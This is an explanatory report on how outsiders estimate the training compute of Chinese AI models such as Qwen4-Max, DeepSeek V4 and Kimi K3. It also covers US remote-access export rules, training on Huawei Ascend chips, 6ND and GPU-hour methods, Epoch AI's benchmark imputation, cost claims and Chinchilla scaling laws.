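Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud provider, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. Hardwareluxx's *Qwen4-Max* reported that the model has the same 2.4 trillion total parameters as its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, but uses 25 per cent fewer of them per token. That implies about 95 billion active parameters for Qwen3.8-Max. If Alibaba trained both models on the same amount of text, Qwen4-Max took a quarter less compute to train. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. The same amount would put Qwen4-Max at about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but a smaller token count could put it below.

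ByteDance is the most important gap in the table. Its Doubao chatbot is one of the most popular in China, but the company hasn't published the size of its main Doubao models. It has published the weights of a much smaller model, Seed-OSS, which has 36 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. That implies about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, but it doesn't indicate how much ByteDance uses for its best models.

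Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, announced ERNIE 5.0 with 2.4 trillion total parameters. This total is of little use without the number of parameters active per token. Qwen4-Max has the same total, but ERNIE 5.0 could use half or twice as much compute per token.

The remaining internet and consumer companies have published more. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, Ant runs the payment service Alipay, Meituan delivers food, and Xiaomi makes phones and cars. All four have released weights for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Training Meituan's LongCat-Flash took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the same calculation, about a third of the threshold. The ability to train such models has therefore spread well beyond specialist AI companies.

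Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, dated Alibaba's first trillion-parameter model to September 2025 and listed DeepSeek and Xiaomi among the companies that had followed by June 2026. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Xiaomi's trillion-parameter model does fewer operations per token than Tencent's 2024 model, which has well under half as many parameters. Parameter count, which Chang calls a primary measure of a model's capabilities, is therefore not a reliable guide to how much computation a model does per token.

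### The compute gap with the United States

The best-known comparison of training compute in China and elsewhere comes from Epoch AI. It took the ten largest models at each point in time from Chinese developers and the ten largest from everyone else, kept the ones that work with language, and fitted a trend line to each group. Since late 2021, the compute of the leading Chinese models had grown 2.9 times a year, against 4.8 times a year elsewhere. On that trend, Chinese developers would have needed about two years to reach the level that the others had reached in January 2025, which implies a roughly eightfold gap in compute.

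The figures depend on choices in the analysis. With only the largest model in each group, the rates were much closer together, at 3.1 and 4.2 times a year. Another way of fitting the Chinese trend gave 3.5 times a year and a gap of 1.5 years. Epoch AI also had to infer the compute of 11 models from their benchmark scores, and warned that its coverage of Chinese models may be worse.

The data stop at 7 January 2025, so Hunyuan-Large is the only model in the table that they include. If both of Epoch AI's preferred growth rates had continued, the gap would have grown to about twentyfold by the end of 2026. The few figures available since January 2025 are consistent with a gap of that size. Even with as many tokens as V4 Pro, K3's pretraining would have taken only about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, which xAI had released 17 months earlier. This comparison covers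 only two runs and leaves out K3's post-training. It also doesn't show how much of the gap Chinese developers can make up through better methods.

Chinese companies also have much less hardware. Epoch AI puts their share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 per cent. A frontier-scale run is still possible, because the largest Chinese companies can assemble 10,000 chips, which would reach 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks at the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100. Runs of 10^26 FLOP or more are much harder, because they would occupy the same chips for over a year. More than a dozen developers also share that 5 per cent, and they need some of it to run their products for users.

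At DeepSeek, serving users competes with training for computing power. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reported that users of OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, put 59.2 trillion tokens through V4.1 Flash in the second week of November 2026. That is nearly twice as many tokens as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Flash. Running a model on a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, and a developer can reuse some earlier results, but this is still a great deal of computing for one marketplace in one week. From 16 November, DeepSeek limited use of its free chatbot so that paying customers would have enough capacity.

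DeepSeek is well funded, but it will need chips for the data centre it plans to build. OhmyNews reported that the company raised more than 50 billion yuan in June and about 100 billion in October, and that most of this will go into the data centre.

### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by making weaker versions for the Chinese market, first the H800 and later the H20. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, but its model page for V4 doesn't name the training chips. Moonshot doesn't name the chips it used to train K3 either. According to the notes under its benchmark results, it ran some of the tests on H20s where the official set-up calls for H100s. So Moonshot has access to H20s, but it is unclear whether it trained K3 on them.

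Until November 2026, the controls mostly covered shipments. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, including some in Southeast Asia. A Chinese developer could therefore have trained a model on Nvidia's best chips without importing any, and estimates based only on chips inside China miss that capacity.

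The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, has tried to close this route with a rule on remote access. It announced the rule in mid-November, and the rule came into force on 19 November (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries, so using a foreign subsidiary doesn't avoid it.

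"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, put that at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At the speed assumed above, 750 H100s would need about 17 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese developer can therefore rent enough chips for experiments and small models without triggering the requirement, but not enough for a frontier-scale run in a reasonable time. It could try to spread a run over several data centres that each stay below the limit, but the threshold counts linked data centres together, and large training runs need fast connections between the chips.

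Other parts of the rule also affect Chinese developers. Exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, chip factories must also presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore restricted, and they have fewer ways to show otherwise. 72news.ru noted that this makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own advanced designs made abroad.

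It is too early to judge the rule's effect. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the start date, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, and a regulator may find it hard to tell that work from other uses of the same chips. Much also depends on how many licences BIS grants and how well exporters know their customers. The rule can't affect any of the models in the table, because their developers had finished or nearly finished pretraining before it took effect.

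### State-linked groups and training on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have tried to reduce their dependence on Nvidia by training on chips designed in China, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line. A claim that a model runs on Chinese chips may refer to using the finished model, post-training it or pretraining it. Using a finished model is the easiest, since a developer can divide the work among many small groups of chips. Post-training is harder, and pretraining a large model is the hardest, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks and a fault in one can interrupt the whole run. MiniMax's claim that M4 works efficiently on Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, is about running the finished model.

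Huawei has provided the strongest evidence that Ascend chips can handle large pretraining runs. Its April 2025 technical report on Pangu Ultra describes pretraining a dense model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend chips. Huawei used 13.2 trillion tokens, so the completed run took about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly the threshold. Dense models are simpler to spread across chips than mixtures of experts, which makes this an easier test. Huawei partly addressed that objection a month later with Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion total and 39 billion active parameters and which it trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

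Huawei designs the chips and their software and had a commercial reason to show that they work, so its success is weaker evidence that an ordinary customer could do the same. It also did not release Pangu Ultra's weights, so outsiders could not test the model.

China Telecom, a state-owned telephone and internet company, is closer to an ordinary Huawei customer. According to *Китай обучил ИИ-модель на 285 млрд параметров*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the company trained Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to the more common American framework PyTorch. It published the weights and also converted them to PyTorch format so that others can run the model without Huawei's tools.

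Xing4.1 is small for a cluster of that size. If each 910C sustained 2.5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a little below the speed assumed for an H100, the cluster could reach 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks. But with 17 billion active parameters, the model would have needed 98 trillion tokens to use that much compute. With V4 Pro's token count, it would have used about a third of it. China Telecom has therefore shown that a company other than Huawei can pretrain a useful mixture of experts on these chips, but it hasn't shown a frontier-scale run. Outsiders can use the open weights to check the model's size and test its abilities, but not to confirm which chips trained it, so the hardware claim still depends on China Telecom's word.

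A third claim involves DeepSeek's largest model. In June, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported that, according to the Shenzhen government, a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had handled "full-parameter post-training". Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026) instead names the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute as the team's leader. The team began with weights that DeepSeek had already pretrained.

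The work shows that Huawei's chips can hold the model and coordinate updates to all 1.6 trillion of its parameters. But 1,000 chips at the speed assumed for Xing4.1 would have needed about 15 months to repeat V4 Pro's pretraining. The headline could easily lead a reader to think that Huawei's chips had produced DeepSeek's model.

iFlytek, a speech-technology company, makes a vaguer claim. Global Times reported that the company developed Spark-X2.6 using only Chinese computing infrastructure and that it runs the model on a cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips. That cluster serves users, and its size is no evidence about the training run. With 30 billion active parameters, the model would have needed 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than any developer in the table has disclosed.

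The larger companies have so far announced plans or given few details. According to OhmyNews, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said on 19 November that the company was already training its next Qwen models on chips from its chip subsidiary, T-Head, but Alibaba has not disclosed the scale. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributed its claim to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, which cited unnamed industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, described the Ascend 950 as the planned main hardware for that run.

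Some caution about the DeepSeek report is warranted because, according to press reports in August 2025, the company tried to train a successor to its R1 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical problems. A completed V5 run on Ascend chips, with a published token count, would be much better evidence than anything available now.

Supply may be as large an obstacle as quality. 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026) reported that demand for the 950DT jumped after the November rule, and that some recent orders would not arrive until the second half of 2027. One 950DT has 30 to 40 per cent of the performance of an Nvidia B200 when running DeepSeek's models, according to figures DeepSeek published, so a Chinese developer needs about three to match one B200. The ratio could be different for training.

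Huawei tries to compensate by connecting many chips into "supernodes". Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that customers had installed more than 1,000 supernodes of the older 910C. If each has the standard 384 chips, that is at least 384,000 chips, or about 47 clusters the size of the one China Telecom used. So China has many Ascend chips, but banks, hospitals, telecoms companies and factories have bought a lot of them. The 950DT supernodes, which Huawei intends mainly for training, were still in testing, and large deliveries were due around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Few developers are likely to complete a frontier-scale run on them before mid-2027.

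### Why outsiders know so much about these runs

Outsiders can do most of these calculations because the developers published the numbers. American companies used to publish more too, but in 2023 OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its technical report, citing competition and safety.

Chinese developers publish weights partly for commercial reasons. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* argues that Chinese laboratories used free models to attract attention while charging for subscriptions and for access through their own servers. Open weights also suit customers who do not want to send their data to a Chinese company. Xataka reports that the British financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers writing code with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on Revolut's own servers. The chip shortage probably makes publishing weights more appealing, because when models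 run on other people's hardware, developers can win users abroad without having the chips to serve them.

A little-known company has to persuade customers and investors that it did the work itself, and a detailed report that other engineers can follow is more convincing than a table of scores. Such reports also help with recruiting and let developers learn from one another. China Telecom, for example, built Xing4.1 with two methods for handling long texts that DeepSeek had described publicly.

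However, the developers choose what to disclose, and they tend to disclose more about design than about hardware. A full account of the hardware could reveal chips that they rented abroad or bought through intermediaries. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest buyers of AI chips, have published less about their best models than DeepSeek has about V4. A ranking of Chinese developers by the quality of their reports would put DeepSeek and Moonshot at the top, and could miss a larger training run at ByteDance.

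The most capable models are becoming less open. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the model with earlier Qwen flagships, although Alibaba had already kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max closed in 2025. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after launch, under a licence that requires a security review from providers with more than $10 billion in revenue. It has promised to release GLM-5.4's weights once it finishes its safety work, but has not given a date. Xataka is sceptical and suggests that Z.ai now has enough customers to charge for what it used to give away.

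Alibaba did not release Qwen4-Max's weights. It published the model's total and active parameter counts, but not the number of training tokens. If other Chinese developers do the same, outsiders will no longer be able to run the best Chinese models themselves, but they may still know how large the models are.

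## Estimating how much compute a training run used

Most of the compute figures so far assume six operations per active parameter per token. This method requires a parameter count and a token count. If a developer instead publishes the chips and training time it used, outsiders can estimate compute from those. If it publishes none of these figures, they can only estimate compute from the model's benchmark scores. Each method is less reliable than the one before.

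### Counting the operations

A language model works mainly by multiplying numbers that represent a token by the model's parameters and adding up the results. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so making a prediction (the forward pass) takes about two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse to find out how each parameter should change. In every layer, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on its input. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. The backward pass therefore takes about four operations per parameter, which brings the total to about six per parameter for each token. Changing the parameters adds almost no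 compute, because it happens only once per batch of many millions of tokens.

Training compute is often estimated as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation. D includes repeated passes over the same text, so if a developer reports only the size of its text collection, the estimate will be too low if the model trained on that collection more than once.

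Llama 3.1 405B is the simplest case because it is dense. With 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to 15.6 trillion tokens. The close match is reassuring, but Meta may have calculated its figure the same way.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters. The earlier figure of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4 Pro is based on 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's model page lists the token count only as "more than 32T", and 32 trillion would give 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

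Mistakenly using total parameters would put V4 Pro at 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 33 times too high and more than two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. The same mistake would raise the estimate for Moonshot's K2 from 3.0 × 10^24 to 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, above the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

In experiments reported in *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot increased the total number of experts while keeping the number of active parameters, and therefore the compute per token, constant. The model's prediction error fell, which helps explain why developers add so many parameters that most tokens never use. A design that used one in 48 experts reached the same error with 1.69 times less compute than one that used one in eight. However, extra experts make training harder to organise.

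The formula leaves out operations that involve no parameters. The most important are in attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The number of comparisons grows with the length of the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's report on GPT-3, ignored these operations because they typically made up less than 10 per cent of the compute. DeepSeek trained V4 on passages that grew in stages from about 4,000 tokens to 1 million, but designed it to skip or compress most of the comparisons. The formula puts V4 Pro's pretraining 3 per cent below the EU threshold, and attention could still add more than that.

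### Working from chips and time

The other direct method is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips achieve. Utilisation is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

DeepSeek V3, the 2024 model that preceded V4, is a good test because DeepSeek published the figures for both methods. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and 2.788 million GPU-hours for the run. A GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, so the run would have taken about 57 days on the whole cluster. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the H800's maximum speed as 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the run could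 have used at most 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. At that rate, the hardware estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is 3.0 to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10^24 for 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which is within that range.

The agreement is less close than it looks, because DeepSeek did most of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process about one and a half times as fast. This raises the range to 4.6–7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the 6ND figure would then imply a utilisation of only 22 per cent. That is still plausible, since Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for the H800, which has slower memory and connections between chips than the H100. But someone who knew only the chips and the hours could have overestimated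 V3's compute by a factor of two.

If a developer publishes the figures for both methods, an outsider can calculate the utilisation. The table shows the result for four runs, using the peak speed for 16-bit numbers, which is the same for all three types of chip. The GPU-hours for Llama come from Willison's *DeepSeek v3*, and the other inputs come from *Buy versus Build an LLM*.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute by 6ND | GPU-hours | Implied utilisation |
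|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 30.84 million (H100) | 33% |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 6 million (H200) | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.788 million (H800) | 33% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.376 million (H100) | 24% |

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has the lowest figure partly because its hours include post-training and evaluation. Utilisation of about 30 per cent is therefore a sensible assumption for runs on these chips, and it matches the 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second assumed for an H100 in earlier sections. But four runs are a small sample, and Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training compute. Its older guide lists figures from 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 56.5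 per cent for Google's LaMDA.

The table also accounts for most of the difference in GPU-hours between V3 and Llama, which drew a lot of attention when DeepSeek released V3. Llama took 11 times as many GPU-hours, and it used 11 times as many parameters per token on almost the same amount of text. DeepSeek's chips did not do more work per hour. V3 needed about an eleventh of the operations, and DeepSeek's achievement was to get a good model out of so few.

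If a developer publishes the number of chips but not the training time, as Microsoft did for MAI-1-preview, the method can only show how long a run of a given size would have taken. It can't be used for V4 Pro because DeepSeek has not named the chips.

Regulators can also check a developer's declared figure by comparing the two methods. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists this as one possible way to verify a declaration. Anyone can count the active parameters of an open-weight model, so a developer who wanted to mislead would have to invent both a token count and a matching number of GPU-hours.

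### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes neither set of figures, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, a method called imputation. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known. The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape on which scores start low, rise quickly as compute increases, and level off near the maximum. Epoch AI then uses each curve to convert the model's score into a compute estimate, and takes the median of these estimates. The estimates are less reliable near the top of a curve, where a difference of one or two points in the score can correspond to a very large difference in compute.

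To check the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute was known, refitted the curves, and estimated those models' compute from their scores.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
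| Llama 3 8B, with the whole family left out | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, with the whole family left out | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B, with the whole family left out | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The average error is the factor of 2.2 given earlier, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. An error of that size can easily put a model on the wrong side of the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B both took less than that to train, but were estimated to have taken more. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If it is off by a factor of five, the true figure could be as low as 8 × 10^24 or as high as 1.9 × 10^26.

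The largest error was for DeepSeek V2, which got more capability out of each operation than the models used to fit the curves. The method treated this efficiency as extra compute. The same error is likely for a model distilled from a stronger one, and for any newer model, since training methods improve over time. Epoch AI therefore fit the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, because the method would probably have overestimated its compute.

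Seven of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have compute figures that come mainly from imputation: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. These figures can't be used to show that more compute leads to higher scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, lies close to the curve on a chart of scores against compute because Epoch AI used the curve to place it there, so including such models makes the relationship look tighter than the evidence supports. The figures also can't show that a developer is unusually efficient, because the method assumes ordinary efficiency. Epoch AI advises analysts to exclude these models from such comparisons, and its database lists the estimation method, which makes them easy to filter out.

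Imputation may also affect Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American compute, which relied on 11 imputed figures. If the Chinese models with imputed figures were more efficient than the models used to fit the curves, they used less compute than Epoch AI estimated, and the gap between the two countries was larger.

### What the estimates leave out

6ND normally covers only pretraining, while the EU's count also includes fine-tuning and synthetic data. Developers may estimate the total from either the hardware or the architecture, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Erben and colleagues recommended counting all compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, with specific exceptions.

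Reinforcement learning is the hardest part to estimate from outside. The compute depends on how many answers the model produces for each task and how long they are, and developers rarely publish either number. Hardware figures are also less useful here, because chips do much less work per hour when they generate text. How much less is uncertain. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning in their main text, but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix.

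MiniMax disclosed that the reinforcement learning stage for its 2025 reasoning model M1 used 512 H800s for three weeks, or about 258,000 GPU-hours. At 1 to 20 per cent of peak speed, that is 9 × 10^21 to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. MiniMax had also continued pretraining an earlier model on 7.5 trillion tokens, which took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning therefore added less than a tenth to the compute used for that pretraining, and leaving it out of the estimate would have made little difference. Leaving it out is no longer safe, because if a company uses half of the compute for a model on reinforcement learning, as MiniMax now plans to do, 6ND gives only half of the total.

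The estimate also excludes V4 Pro's post-training, for which *DeepSeek-V4* gives no compute figure. This stage more likely than not added the 3 to 6 per cent needed to take the model over the EU threshold, though it is unclear how much of the specialist models' training the EU would count.

Generating synthetic data also takes compute. Moonshot compared three ways of training an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text, and tested each on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

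- With the original text repeated ten times, the model scored 23.8 per cent.
- With one rewritten version repeated ten times, it scored 27.4 per cent.
- With ten different rewritten versions, each used once, it scored 28.9 per cent.

All three methods used about the same amount of training text, so 6ND gives about the same compute for each, although the third needed ten times as much rewriting as the second. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter of the model generating it. Arcee's Trinity Large used over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. If a model with 10 billion active parameters generated them, that took at least 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 12 per cent of the compute used to pretrain Trinity.

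Some compute is wasted. V4's training error occasionally jumped, and DeepSeek had to resume from an earlier saved version. The chips repeated that work, but the figure of 33 trillion tokens presumably includes it only once. DeepSeek later automated the process, adding a mode that slowed training by about 20 per cent while active, and it describes the overall overhead as negligible. GPU-hours may include such repeats. Neither method includes runs that a developer abandoned and never mentioned, and outsiders cannot estimate those.

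### What a cost claim covers

The best-known cost claim in the field is that DeepSeek trained V3 for $5.576 million. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so the figure is an estimate of the cost of renting the chips for the final run. It excludes staff, chip purchases and, as DeepSeek said at the time, earlier research and experiments. Only about 5,000 of the GPU-hours were for post-training, during which, as Willison notes, V3 learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models. The figure also excludes the compute used to train those models.

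The cost estimate also depends on the rental price. Denain and Wu consider $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour plausible, which would put the same run at $4.2 million to $8.4 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, close to the reported number, but a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower hourly price. Dollar figures for two models are therefore comparable only if they use the same price.

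*Olmo 3* (2025) criticises single dollar figures and instead reports elapsed time, about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This includes some trial and error, such as a fine-tuning stage for which the team tried four settings in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. It does not include the research that produced the recipe. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* similarly argues that Anthropic would not have had to raise billions from Google and Amazon if it had needed only the tens of millions of dollars spent on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

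Denain and Wu estimated how much of a company's research and development (R&D) compute goes into final training runs. They used data from MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They converted the compute used to train each company's released models into dollars, with assumed utilisation and rental prices, and compared it with the disclosed spending. They matched each period's spending with models released about a quarter later, because companies pay for training months before a release.

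| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, models that the companies never released, and other research. The shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and leaving out the company's video models lowers its share to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's spending includes only fees to outside computing providers, not its own hardware. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

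At these shares, a company whose final runs cost $5.6 million would spend roughly $25 million to $60 million on R&D compute. DeepSeek may have spent more while developing V3, since it released other models in the same period. A company that follows the leaders might skip some experiments because it already knows which methods work. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

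Z.ai's spending also provides a check on Epoch AI's imputed estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GLM-4-Plus, which Z.ai released in August 2024. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of that size on H800s would cost about $80 million. In the year from July 2024, Z.ai spent about $27 million on all its final runs. It would have paid for GLM-4-Plus mostly before that year, but it is unlikely to have spent three times that amount on one earlier model, so the imputed figure is probably well above the true one.

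## What the size of a run says about capability

Outsiders estimate training compute to infer what a model can do. Scaling laws support part of this inference. They are formulas that estimate how accurately a model will predict text, given its number of parameters and the amount of text in its training run. Researchers fit them to many small runs and extrapolate to a large one, which a developer can usually afford only once. The relationship between predicting text accurately and answering questions or writing software well is much less regular.

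### From Kaplan's advice to the Chinchilla rule

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5 per cent.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss followed a power law, falling by about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. They advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would build a model about five and a half times as large and train it on less than twice as much text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both fit this pattern. Each trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

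*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) showed that the large language models of the time wasted compute. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute budget and varied the model's size to find the size with the lowest loss. As the budget grew, the best number of parameters and the best number of training tokens increased in equal proportion, so a developer that doubles the size of a model should also double its training text.

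Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because they used the same training schedule for every model. The schedule shrinks the parameter adjustments as training proceeds. They used a model's loss partway through training to estimate how it would do with less text, but a shorter run that completed its own schedule would have reached a lower loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the corrected advice let developers reach the same loss with 1.75 times less compute at the scale of GPT-2, and 4 times less at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model.

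Hoffmann and colleagues also wrote the loss as a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the published constants were inaccurate because the fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. Those constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods.

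With the corrected constants (E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085, β = 0.366), the formula explains the best-known test of the rule. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla using about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for few parameters | Penalty for little text | Predicted loss |
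|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher was short of text, while Chinchilla's two penalties are almost equal. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent.

Training a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, at six operations per parameter per token, takes 120 × N² operations. The best dense model for 10^25 FLOP would therefore have about 290 billion parameters and train on 5.8 trillion tokens. Returns also diminish. Moving from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP reduces the two penalties together by about a third, but the total loss by less than 2 per cent.

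The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises only training compute. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a developer with many users may prefer to train a small model on more tokens than the rule recommends. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 38 tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 1,875. A high ratio is therefore normal, but a dense model with far fewer than 20 tokens per parameter is probably too large for the amount of text its developer used.

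### What mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning changed

Most new large models are mixtures of experts, for which the 20-token rule needs rethinking. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant, the company behind Ling-1T, measured how much compute this design saves. They trained a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. Across more than 300 models, the saving grew with the compute budget and as a smaller share of the experts were used for each token.

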